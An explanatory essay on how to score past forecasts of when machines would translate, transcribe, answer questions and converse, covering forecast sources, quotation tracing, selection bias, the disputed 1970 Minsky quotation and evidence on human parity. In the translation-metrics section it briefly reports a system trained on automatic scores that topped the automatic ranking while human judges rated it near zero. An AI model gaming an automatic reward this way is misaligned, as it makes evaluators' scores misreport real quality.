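# Scoring Past Predictions About When Machines Would Understand Natural Language

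## Machine language abilities and the forecasts made about them

Natural language is the language people speak and write, as opposed to programming languages. Attempts to make machines handle it are about as old as the electronic computer. In March 1947 Warren Weaver, a vice president of the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote to the mathematician Norbert Wiener at MIT, asking whether a computer might translate. In July 1949 he sent a memorandum on the idea to about 200 acquaintances. In *The precursors and the pioneers*, a history of those years, Hutchins credits the memorandum with launching machine translation as a research field in the United States.

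The forecasts are as old as the research. Wiener answered Weaver's letter within two months and saw little hope, because he thought the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague. Since then, researchers, futurists, expert panels and funding agencies have predicted when machines would translate, take dictation, answer questions or hold a conversation, or have predicted that they would not. Many of the dates they named have now passed, so we can ask who was accurate and what we can learn from their record about today's timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level of general ability.

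### Five abilities

People have used "understanding language" to mean at least five abilities. Machines did not reach them all at the same time, so a forecast can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

A program can translate a good deal of text without knowledge of the world, but it can fail on a very simple sentence. Bar-Hillel (1960) gave the famous example in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. Little John is looking for his toy box, and finally he finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens, so the pen must be a playpen. A program without that knowledge could not work this out even if it processed the whole paragraph or book. Bar-Hillel was quite willing to believe that such sentences are rare in scientific papers. A machine might therefore produce useful translations of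 chemistry papers and still be unable to answer a question about where John's box was.

A Bell Labs abstract, *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), defined speech transcription as converting speech to ordinary text "without regard for meaning". The usual measure is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best systems had error rates of 20–30% in 2005, and the best one now gets about 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech. But a machine can transcribe speech well and still answer questions about it wrongly. *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take in Persian audio, found that transcription errors carried through into the answers on tasks such as translation, where the words themselves hold the answer. On reasoning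 questions, and on questions about tone of voice or Persian culture, the quality of the transcript made little difference from item to item, and the models failed for other reasons.

The Bell Labs abstract used "understanding" to mean acting on speech, that is, doing what the speaker asks or answering the speaker's question. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. Simulated customers phoned the systems, and the test checked whether the company's database ended up in the right state. GPT-5, working in typed text, completed 85% of the tasks. The voice systems, all released between December 2025 and February 2026, completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. In one call about a jigsaw puzzle, the system heard the customer say "Give me a moment" to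 somebody else, took the words as addressed to it, and broke off to tell her to take her time. A newer paper, *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), found a similar gap on one task, where text models asked their partner in 68–90% of runs and speech models in 16–39%.

Answering questions about a text is the ability that schools test as reading comprehension. Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, shows a system reading a phone review and correctly giving the price, the screen size and the optical zoom. Such a system can often succeed by copying a few words from the text, so it doesn't have to compose sentences as a translator or a conversational partner must. It may also find those words by a shortcut. In 2017 the best system on SQuAD, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing systems) built from Wikipedia paragraphs, scored 84.7%, compared with 91.2%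 for people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added to each paragraph a sentence that shared words with the question but did not answer it. People could see that the sentence was irrelevant. The average score of 16 systems, however, fell from 75% to 36%, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports. The systems had been relying on matching words more than the ordinary test revealed.

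Most people picture a conversation when they hear that a machine understands language, but conversation is also the easiest language ability to fake for a few minutes. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that played a psychotherapist by following rules. If a user typed a sentence beginning "I am", the program could ask "How long have you been" and paste in the rest, regardless of its meaning. Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role because a therapist may seem to know almost nothing. A therapist who hears about a boat ride and says "Tell me about boats" seems to have a reason for asking, so ELIZA could reply in the same way without being able to answer any questions about boats.

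A machine can also fail a Turing test despite having strong language abilities. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people held five-minute typed conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the human. They picked GPT-4.5, which was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. They picked GPT-4o, the baseline, 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA (23%), even though GPT-4o could do far more with language.

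Whether a machine with all five abilities really understands language is a separate question. On one traditional view, a word's meaning is the set of things in the world that it describes, which a system trained only on text cannot access. On another, a word's meaning depends on the contexts in which it appears. Manning takes a middle position, that understanding consists of a network of connections and comes in degrees. Someone who has held a shehnai, an Indian wind instrument, and someone who has only read about a wedding with shehnais know different things about what the word means. By that standard, he has no doubt that language models learn meanings, though often incomplete ones. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, says that the answer depends on the criteria one picks. A forecast that machines will take dictation can be scored without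 settling this question, but for a forecast that machines will "understand", the fair approach is to give a verdict under each meaning the forecaster could have had in mind.

### Four technical periods

The methods behind these abilities changed three times. Manning (2026) dates the changes to about 1993, 2013 and 2022 in his Stanford lecture *History of Natural Language Processing*. These dates are approximate, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places the arrival of statistical methods in the 1980s and of neural networks after about 2010.

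At first, people wrote the machine's knowledge of language by hand. In the late 1940s Richard Richens, a British plant-breeding specialist, proposed splitting words into stems and endings, so that the Latin *amat* would yield "love" from the stem and "third person singular" from the ending. He and the computer builder Andrew Booth tried the method on French. Hutchins records that the opening of one sentence, French for "It is not surprising to find", came out as "v not is not/step astonish v of establish", where "v" marks an untranslated word. By the 1970s hand-built programs could handle grammar and pronouns, at least within a small subject such as toy blocks on a table. Hand-written rules made it possible for computers to process language, but they were brittle because everyday speech is full of idioms and ambiguities that no rule-writer has foreseen.

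Statistical methods replaced hand-written rules with counts of how words are used. Translation programs, for example, learned from large collections of documents that people had already translated. Correcting a typing error works on the same principle. A program that finds the non-word "acress" between "versatile" and "whose" can compare how likely "actress" and "across" are to appear there. In figures from Manning's lecture, "actress" follows "versatile" with probability 0.0019 and "whose" follows "actress" with probability 0.0043. For "across" the two figures are 0.000092 and 0.000026. Multiplying each pair makes "actress" about 3,400 times as likely, without using any information about what the words mean. Counting gave machines broad coverage of ordinary text, which most people first encountered in Google Translate after its launch in 2006. It also led researchers to set aside full understanding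 and work on narrower tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and picking out names.

Neural networks changed how machines represent words. A counting program treats "laptop" and "tablet" as two unrelated symbols. A neural network turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and learns to give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, so what it learns about one carries over to the other. Speech recognition improved first, with the word error rate on one standard test dropping from 23.6% to 16.1%. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in late 2016. In 2017 a Google team introduced the Transformer, a network that adjusts each word's vector based on all the other words around it, so that "pen" beside "toy box" can end up with a different vector from "pen" beside "ink". But for most of this period, builders trained a separate system for each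 task.

Large language models ended that separation. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explored the idea in 1948, and a group at IBM gave it its modern form and name in 1975, for uses such as spelling correction and speech recognition. According to Manning's lecture, people did not consider it a path to artificial intelligence. That view changed as the models grew. Grammar and facts about the world both help to predict the next word, so a large enough network trained on enough text learns a great deal of both. Language models thus acquired something close to a universal encyclopedia as a by-product of prediction. Bar-Hillel had called the proposal to equip a translation machine with one "utterly chimerical".

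Language models still had to learn to respond to requests, since an early model given a question might just rephrase it. Popescu-Belis explains that OpenAI dealt with this by training with tens of thousands of instructions answered by people, and with a model of how people rate responses. ChatGPT followed at the end of 2022. One system could now translate, summarise, answer questions and chat on request. Translation specialists also build on such models. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes using them for all 23 language directions of the field's annual competition. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), general-purpose systems such as GPT 5.5 consistently rank near the top, though the judge is also a language model.

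Two people in 1960 could have predicted the same year for machine translation while expecting very different paths to it. One might have foreseen steady progress on each ability separately, and the other nothing for decades and then nearly everything at once. The difference matters for scoring because they would have been right or wrong for very different reasons.

### Four kinds of forecast

A dated forecast is a claim that a described ability will or will not exist by a given year or within a given number of years. Such forecasts come from four kinds of source, and some are easier to score than others.

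Most of the early forecasts are remarks by individuals in letters, papers, books and interviews. They often include reasons, so a reader can check the argument as well as the date, but they are usually vague. In a 1947 letter, Weaver asked only for "inelegant (but intelligible)" translations of scientific material. Bar-Hillel wrote in 1951 that fully automatic translation of high accuracy was "not achievable in the foreseeable future", and in 1960 he made explicit that he was comparing machines with a qualified human translator. Because the two men set different standards, a machine could satisfy Weaver without disproving Bar-Hillel's claim. Neither named a year, so a scorer has to decide what period "foreseeable" covers before reaching a verdict.

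Expert panels produce a single forecast from a group. An early, informal example is the first conference on machine translation, which brought eighteen people to MIT in June 1952. Hutchins reports that they generally agreed on next steps, including "an operating automatic dictionary at the end of approximately 12 months". Later organisers formalised the procedure in the Delphi survey, which polls experts in several rounds and shows them the group's earlier answers between rounds. Pooling opinions cancels out some individual quirks but does much less to correct errors that the whole group shares. The eighteen people at MIT were likely to share some errors because they had all come out of enthusiasm for machine translation.

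Funding documents set targets for performance on a particular test by a particular year, as the US Defense Department's research agency did for speech in the 1970s. These targets are often the easiest to score, because somebody had to decide whether the contractors had met them. They are also the hardest to interpret, because an agency may set a target it expects researchers to miss, to make them stretch, or a safe one, so that it can report success. A missed target shows that the work fell short of the plan, but it is weaker evidence about what anyone at the agency believed.

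Surveys and tournaments collect probabilities. A survey may ask hundreds of researchers for the year by which they think machines have an even chance of having a given ability. A forecasting tournament asks participants for probabilities on questions with fixed closing dates and ranks them by how well they did. Numerical forecasts are much less vague than phrases like "foreseeable future", but they are harder to judge from a single outcome. If a forecaster gave an event a 30% chance and it happened, she was not necessarily wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen quite often. Judging her requires many of her forecasts and a rule for scoring them together.

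## Collecting past forecasts and checking what was said

A scorer needs many forecasts, and how she searches for them can determine the result. If she starts from quotations she already knows, she will mostly collect famous forecasts, and forecasts about computers often become famous because they failed. Before searching, she should therefore write down which years she will cover, which journals, books, newspapers and reports she will read, which abilities count, and when she will stop. She should also set the grounds for excluding a forecast in advance. Otherwise she may be tempted to call a forecast too vague because it doesn't fit the pattern.

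Publishing a study's plan helps readers judge whether later changes to it matter. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of old long-range forecasts, and its plan was posted on a public register. The researchers later changed some of the source documents, because one did not meet the criteria and they needed others to reach a target of at least 400 forecasts. Muehlhauser disclosed the change in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019).

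### From quotation to record

The next step is to trace each quotation to its first printing, because retellings lose context. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in an earlier study of AI forecasts, found that Simon was discussing which jobs people would keep. Simon expected people to have their greatest advantage over machines in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and services "where face-to-face human interaction is of the essence". His technical forecast was still bold, but the short quotation leaves out his expectation that people would go on doing much of the work.

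Later accounts can also change a forecast's date and speaker. Around 1983, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had said in 1958 that machines could already think, learn and create. Muehlhauser traces the statement to a talk Simon gave in 1957. In the same talk, Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That forecast expired in 1967 or 1968, depending on which date the scorer uses, so the scorer should record both when a forecast was spoken and when it was printed.

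The wording of a forecast sometimes changes when it is repeated, as happened to the linguist Léon Dostert's 1954 forecast about machine translation. The *Marvin Minsky* page of Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed forecasts, quotes the co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory as writing in 1967 that "Within a generation the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved." The quotation leaves out what Minsky wrote after "generation", that he was convinced "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". The missing words show how sure he was, and they are the nearest he came to defining "substantially solved". The archive's compiler also counted a generation as thirty years, which gives a date of 1997, while twenty-five years would have given 1992. The safe course is to copy the speaker's words into one column and put the coder's interpretation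 in another.

Each record needs the speaker, the date of the forecast, the exact ability, the date predicted, any hedging words and any condition. For example, in 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone built one in the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. That gives a range from about 1972 to 1989, so recording the forecast as "Good, 1979" would omit both the range and the condition. Good changed his estimate to 1978 in 1962, and by 1970 to about 1994, give or take ten years. All of these forecasts belong in the dataset, but anyone counting how many people held a view should count Good once.

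Some statements lack a detail that a dated forecast needs. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, "if properly programmed", could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long they would have to wait. Minsky had named an ability and a condition but no date.

The next step is to decide whether each statement is a forecast, a goal or a sales claim. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Moravec called that goal plausible for its time, but he was writing 25 years later, so his word is weak evidence of what McCarthy expected. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books quoted a book jacket about coming machines that would "even understand the written and spoken word", which is a sales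 claim. A useful test is to imagine the date passing with no such machine. A forecaster would have to admit a mistake, whereas the head of a project could say that the work had fallen short, and nobody would expect the book's publisher to admit anything. All three kinds are worth keeping, but only forecasts should count towards a forecaster's score.

Coders can bias their reading of a forecast without meaning to. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, recommend that coders look for the most reasonable checkable version of a claim, without strengthening it because they dislike it or weakening it because they agree with it. They also suggest judging non-experts' forecasts without knowing who made them. It seems sensible to do the same for experts, since a coder who has heard that Minsky was reckless may interpret his forecasts as more reckless than they were.

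### Why famous failures mislead

The reviewer who quoted Simon and Newell was arguing that readers should distrust computer enthusiasts, and he introduced the quotation with "One example will do". One example is enough to show that a leading researcher could be badly wrong, but not how often that happened.

Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose people made 100 forecasts, of which 30 came true, and that later writers kept quoting half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. A collector who relies on those writers will find 35 failures and 3 successes, and will conclude that 8% of forecasts came true. The real figure is 30%. In general, if a share *p* of forecasts came true, and later writers preserve true ones with probability *a* and false ones with probability *b*, the collector will see a success rate of

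*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Reading more of the same writers does not help, because the shares of successes and failures they preserve stay the same. Selective preservation can also make the success rate look too high. If writers preserved half of 30 successes and a tenth of 70 failures, the collector would find 15 successes and 7 failures, a success rate of 68% instead of 30%. According to Open Philanthropy's study, people who think long-range forecasting works cite a few forecasts that look prescient, and people who think it doesn't work cite a few that failed badly.

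Minsky made a forecast that was about right, though hardly anyone quotes it. In an interview on Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, he described advising on the film *2001* in the 1960s. The director, Stanley Kubrick, asked him whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky remembered answering that their voices would be very good, but that he doubted "they'll understand what they're saying very well".

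A wider search can find forgotten forecasts, but not opinions that nobody wrote down. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would reach human-level intelligence. Optimists may have had more reason to write about the question.

### Panels, surveys and plans

The best remedy is to use sources that fixed their list of forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. Survey organisers collect and publish cautious forecasts as well as bold ones. Delphi reports and programme plans also contain many items too dull for journalists to repeat. The scorer takes every item about language from such a document.

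Surveys can give a very different picture of expert opinion from press reports. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, and that his more cautious colleagues expected it to take 15. Judging by the magazine alone, mainstream opinion would be about 1985. But Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of these, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The median respondent's date therefore fell between 1992 and 2022. The organisers do not seem to have asked how confident people were.

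Lists of this kind still have faults. Organisers choose whom to invite and what to ask, and some of the people they invite don't answer. The items in a programme plan are goals rather than forecasts. Forecasts from the same panel are not independent pieces of evidence.

### A doubtful case: *Life*, November 1970

The *Life* remark is among the most quoted forecasts in the history of AI, and it is a good test of the procedure. It comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach wrote that Minsky had recently told him "with quiet certitude" to expect "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to educate itself and become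 a genius within months. Other researchers, whom Darrach did not name, thought the timetable somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common remark.

"Read Shakespeare" is the only explicit mention of reading. A machine that only recognised the printed letters would fit the literal words, but next to jokes and office politics they surely mean reading with comprehension. Elsewhere in the article Darrach was much less excited about language, writing that computers were "still in nursery school" with it, that they were not very good at translation, and that Shakey understood about 100 written words. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year attempt to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. Someone starting that project could still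 have expected a machine to read Shakespeare by 1978, but it would have been odd to be certain of it.

Minsky denied having said the words in the quotation, and Muehlhauser collected accounts of the denial. Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI, wrote that Minsky denied it vehemently when he saw it in print. Pamela McCorduck, another historian of AI, wrote that he produced a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up" and said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser did not find the rebuttal, and the earliest evidence he found of Minsky endorsing McCarthy's range dates from 1981.

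The denials probably all go back to Minsky, who might have wanted to disown a failed forecast. But if Crevier is right about the timing, Minsky disowned this one years before its deadline. Darrach's reporting is also open to doubt. Bertram Raphael, one of Shakey's builders, complained that the laboratory was changing computers during Darrach's visits and never demonstrated anything for him. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, confirm that the robot moved to a new computer in 1970. Darrach described it rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, a speed at which it would have covered a kilometre in under ten minutes. Feigenbaum remembers it as slow and laborious, and doubts that it travelled that far in all its years of use. Minsky had also allowed the field a generation in his own book, three years before Darrach's article. The quotation is unreliable, though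 Minsky may well have said something like it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Marvin Minsky, according to Brad Darrach; Minsky denied it |
| Date | Printed 20 November 1970; conversation "recently" |
| Ability | Average human general intelligence, including reading Shakespeare |
| Date named | 1973 to 1978 |
| Hedging words | None in the quotation |
| Condition | None |
| Kind of statement | Forecast |
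| Verdict as printed | False |
| Use | Leave out of Minsky's own score; calculate group results with and without it |

The 15-year remark gets its own row, with no named speaker and a date of 1985. For the language question, the coder should also note that reading Shakespeare was only one part of what the machine had to do, so the failure of the whole forecast does not show when a machine could do that part.

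*Boys Who Cried AI* lists the remark under Minsky's name as a forecast for 1978. Its forecast wait, the time between making a forecast and the date it names, is therefore eight years. Armstrong and Sotala replaced a range with its midpoint, rounded down, which would give 1975 and a wait of five years. It is better to keep both ends of the range. In fairness, the answer to Kubrick should stay out of Minsky's score, as the *Life* quotation does, because it rests on his memory decades later, even though including it would improve his score.

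### What earlier collections found

Armstrong and Sotala worked from a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had assembled it by searching the literature. Armstrong and Sotala sorted the predictions into four types: dates and outcomes, scenarios (if this happens, that will follow), plans (this method would work), and general claims about the field, such as that AI is impossible. Ninety-five of the 257 predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

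Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer where there were several experts. If someone had forecast only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he kept that date unchanged, reasoning that the two kinds of forecast were about equally common and neither was very common. For phrases like "during this century", he had to judge whether the forecaster meant a range or a deadline. Using single years makes the forecasts easy to compare, but it discards the forecasters' uncertainty and relies on one man's interpretation. He and Sotala published the data and invited readers to make their own estimates.

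They found that forecasts made at similar times often differed by fifty years, and that experts' dates looked much like other people's. Thirty-four of the 95 predicted dates fell 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 forecasts came within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Only 15 of the forecasts had failed by then, so the database was more useful for studying how people choose dates than for measuring their accuracy.

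Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts by individuals in a collection that contractors had assembled for the same institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. About 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer spoke to in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. People searching from within the machine-learning community might have found quite different forecasts. The contractors had also often worked without the original sources, and Muehlhauser often found discrepancies when he checked the originals.

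From his own reading, he concluded that the optimism was real but less general than people now suppose. It peaked between 1956 and 1973, among some of the founders. After about 1973 few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and he thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules in a narrow field. Claude Shannon was cautious even at the height of the optimism, writing in 1963 that first-rate machine translation would need "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning" of the text, and that this "may take some time and significant innovation". Pierce listened to McCarthy and Minsky in 1961 and said he was "not at all converted".

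The evidence about sceptics is limited. Shannon was the only early AI scientist Muehlhauser could find who clearly doubted rapid progress, and Pierce said he was no expert on computers. Neither man named a year, so a collection of dated forecasts would omit both. A scorer should list undated doubts separately, or she may mistake the share of optimists in her dataset for their share of the field.

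In 2019 Muehlhauser examined forecasts of ten years or more on any subject, and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague. A 1964 forecast was that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A forecast that machines will "understand speech" is vague in the same way. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. A vague forecast is still usable if every reasonable reading gives the same result.

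Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found no count for that year and had to estimate. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organisers of even the best-known forecasting exercises never went back to check the results.

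The researchers in the commissioned study also treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which is a problem for scoring sceptics in particular. A 1975 forecast described the deep-space antennas that would be operating in 1985, and the researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because the description was already accurate in 1972. They treated negative forecasts the same way, including one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, although these don't predict a first occurrence. Many doubts about machines and language are negative forecasts. The coder should record them as claims about a whole period, which a single adequate machine within that period would refute.

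## Deciding when machines reached each level of ability

To measure how far off a forecast was, a scorer needs a resolution criterion, the test that decides whether the forecast came true, and an outcome date, the year a machine first passed that test. She should fix both before calculating any scores. A more lenient criterion makes optimists look better and sceptics look worse, so she could easily favour one side without noticing.

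Three levels cover most of what forecasters seem to have meant. Output is at the useful level if people who lack the skill or time to do the task themselves use it in practice, despite its errors. It is at the amateur level if it is about as good as the work of a fluent person with no professional training in the task. It is at the professional level if expert judges who can see the full context rate it as good as a trained professional's work.

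When experts disagree about when a machine reached a level, the outcome date is a range, from the year of the earliest defensible claim to the year when the main objection no longer applied. The disagreement often doesn't change the verdict on a forecast. For example, if the range is 2016 to 2025, a forecast of 1975 was much too early whichever year is right.

### Text translation

Scientists were using raw machine translation by the early 1960s. In 1963 Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, began running a Russian-to-English system from Georgetown University at its research centre in Ispra, Italy. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee followed in 1964. When Bozena Henisz-Dostert surveyed the readers in the early 1970s, about nine in ten called the output good or acceptable, presumably because they knew their subjects well enough to work out what garbled sentences meant. Output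 that specialists can use counts as useful translation, so the outcome date for specialists is 1963 or 1964.

The general public got machine translation later than scientists did. The search engine AltaVista put a free translator, Babel Fish, on the web in 1997, and Google launched its own in 2006. By 2016 Google reported more than 500 million users. I therefore date public access to 1997 to 2006. A forecast about scientists reading foreign papers should be scored against the earlier date for scientists, and a forecast about everybody against this later one. Canada's Météo system translated weather bulletins from English into French very well from 1977, but it could handle only sentences about weather, so its success should count only for forecasts limited to a subject that narrow.

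Machine translation reached amateur level with neural networks. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports the scores bilingual raters gave to translations of single sentences, on a scale from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, Google's old statistical system averaged 4.89, the neural system 5.43 and human translators 5.50. From English to Chinese, the three scores were 4.04, 4.59 and 4.99. Few studies have compared machines directly with fluent amateurs, so any date is an inference. For major languages, 2016 to 2018 seems reasonable, because systems came close to human translations in 2016 and matched them in some sentence-by-sentence tests by 2018.

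In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan and colleagues (2018) at Microsoft defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to machine and human translations. Bilingual judges scored the sentences one at a time, and Microsoft's system reached parity by that definition.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) repeated the comparison with professional translators in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* When the translators judged how well single sentences kept the meaning, they preferred the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference that could be chance. With whole documents, they preferred the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%. Some errors are visible only in context, as in one article where the machine translated the name of one phone service three different ways, which a judge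 who saw one sentence at a time could not have noticed.

Toral and colleagues (2018) also found, in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, that about half of the Chinese test text had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and easier to turn back into English. The human translations were better than Microsoft's on text first written in Chinese. The Microsoft result fails the criterion for professional level because that level requires full context, but it is still good evidence for amateur level.

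The evidence for 2018 is stronger for a system that translates English news into Czech. In *Transforming machine translation*, Popel and colleagues (2020) had judges compare its output with a professional agency's work, with the surrounding text in view. The judges rated the machine better at preserving meaning, but they found the human translations more fluent. Someone who cares only about accuracy could therefore date professional-level translation for this one language pair to 2018.

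#### The 2024 and 2025 evaluations

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's largest human evaluation. It groups translations into clusters that judges' scores reliably separate. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translations were in the top cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs. The next year the share fell to 6 of 15, even though the organisers had deliberately chosen harder texts, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with or above the human translation for 10 of the 15 pairs.

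The results varied a lot by language pair. On a scale from 0 to 100, Gemini scored higher than the human translation from English to Russian (83.4 against 70.5) and from Czech to German (90.7 against 82.8). The human translation scored higher than Gemini from English to Icelandic (87.5 against 77.6) and from English to Estonian (83.1 against 78.8).

The choice of judges may matter as much as the language. According to Kocmi and colleagues, professional translators or linguists judged six of the pairs that had a human translation, and the human translation was in the top cluster for five of them. High-scoring members of a paid online crowd, or a university's mix of linguists, researchers and students, judged the other nine, and there the human translation was in the top cluster only for Egyptian Arabic. This fits what happened in 2018, but it doesn't prove that professionals notice faults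 that others miss, because the languages differ too. The organisers add that professionals produced the human translations, but that these did not get the checking that a sworn or published translation gets. They are therefore easier to beat than the best human work.

To test the effect of the judges directly, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had 13 professional translators rejudge the 2024 English-to-Russian translations without time pressure. WMT's own judges had spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage and marked 0.65 errors, while the professionals spent 6.3 minutes and marked 4.66. WMT's judges had given the best machine 90.5 and the human translation 89.1, but the professionals gave both about 83.9. The human translation still had the heavier load of errors, and Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have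 passed human translators in accuracy while lagging in fluency. Popel had found the same pattern in Czech.

Under a fairly strict reading, with professionals judging and context available, the best systems matched a professional translating from English to Russian in 2024. In 2025 they matched one from English to Korean and surpassed one from English to Chinese. That supports a date of 2024 to 2025 for some major language pairs. The date remains disputed because the result depends on the judges and the weight they give to style. It also may not apply to literature. Literary texts received the highest scores in 2025, but the organisers had not selected them for difficulty, and judges who mark errors can give full marks to a translation that loses the author's voice.

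#### The 2026 evaluation and weaker languages

Comparing machines with people became harder in 2026. WMT (2026) planned to have people compare all the submitted systems side by side. But under its rules for quality-scoring programs, any reference translations supplied to those programs would start as machine output, which people would correct or software would select and review (WMT, 2026). When *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* ranked the entries with an automatic judge, machine output that people had corrected came first or second in every language pair where it was entered. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, behind many machines. The automatic judge may simply score polished text higher. If the ranking is right, people now compete best with machines by correcting machine output rather than translating from scratch.

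Automatic scores can be unreliable. In 2025, a system from the Chinese company Tencent came first in the automatic ranking for English to Egyptian Arabic, but human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100. Its developers had trained it with automatic scores as a reward. Wu and colleagues compared the older scoring programs with human scores for 2025 translations, on a scale where 100 would be perfect agreement. The best reached 5 for Chinese and 9 for Russian. Language models that compared two translations at a time reached 23 and 31, still far from reliable.

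People don't agree very well on translation quality either. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a Tencent report on a newer system, describes ten annotators who scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. When they had to choose the better of two translations, they agreed with a panel of experts only 55% of the time on average. Good translations are now so close in quality that ranking them takes a lot of careful judging.

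Judging by automatic scores, machine translation has improved quickly for lower-resource languages, which have little text to train on. In *Hy-MT3*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 93.8 out of 100 on translation between English and 64 of these languages, and 95.2 on a group of better-supported languages. The test texts have been public since 2022, so systems may have seen them in training. Tencent also left Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sami out of its scores for the 2026 competition.

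For some languages, nobody knows how well machines translate. In 2025 the best system for translating English into Maasai scored 9.8, and the organisers called the output largely unusable, partly because systems often wrote Swahili instead. But the human translation scored only 9.6, and the judges agreed less than for any other language pair. Either the human translations or the judging was flawed, so the scores can't be used to compare machines with a competent Maasai translator.

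### Speech transcription

Dragon Systems began selling a dictation program for ordinary computers in 1990, but users had to pause after every word. In 1997 it released NaturallySpeaking, which accepted continuous speech. People who could not or did not want to type used both programs, so machines reached the useful level in 1997 if the forecaster had natural speech in mind, and in 1990 otherwise.

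The dispute about human-level transcription resembles the one about translation. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system got 5.9% of words wrong on recorded telephone conversations between strangers, the same as professional transcribers. IBM then had transcribers work more carefully and measured a human error rate of 5.1%, which Microsoft's system matched in August 2017. The human standard rose because the transcribers took more care, much as the human translation gained on the machine when Popov's judges took more care.

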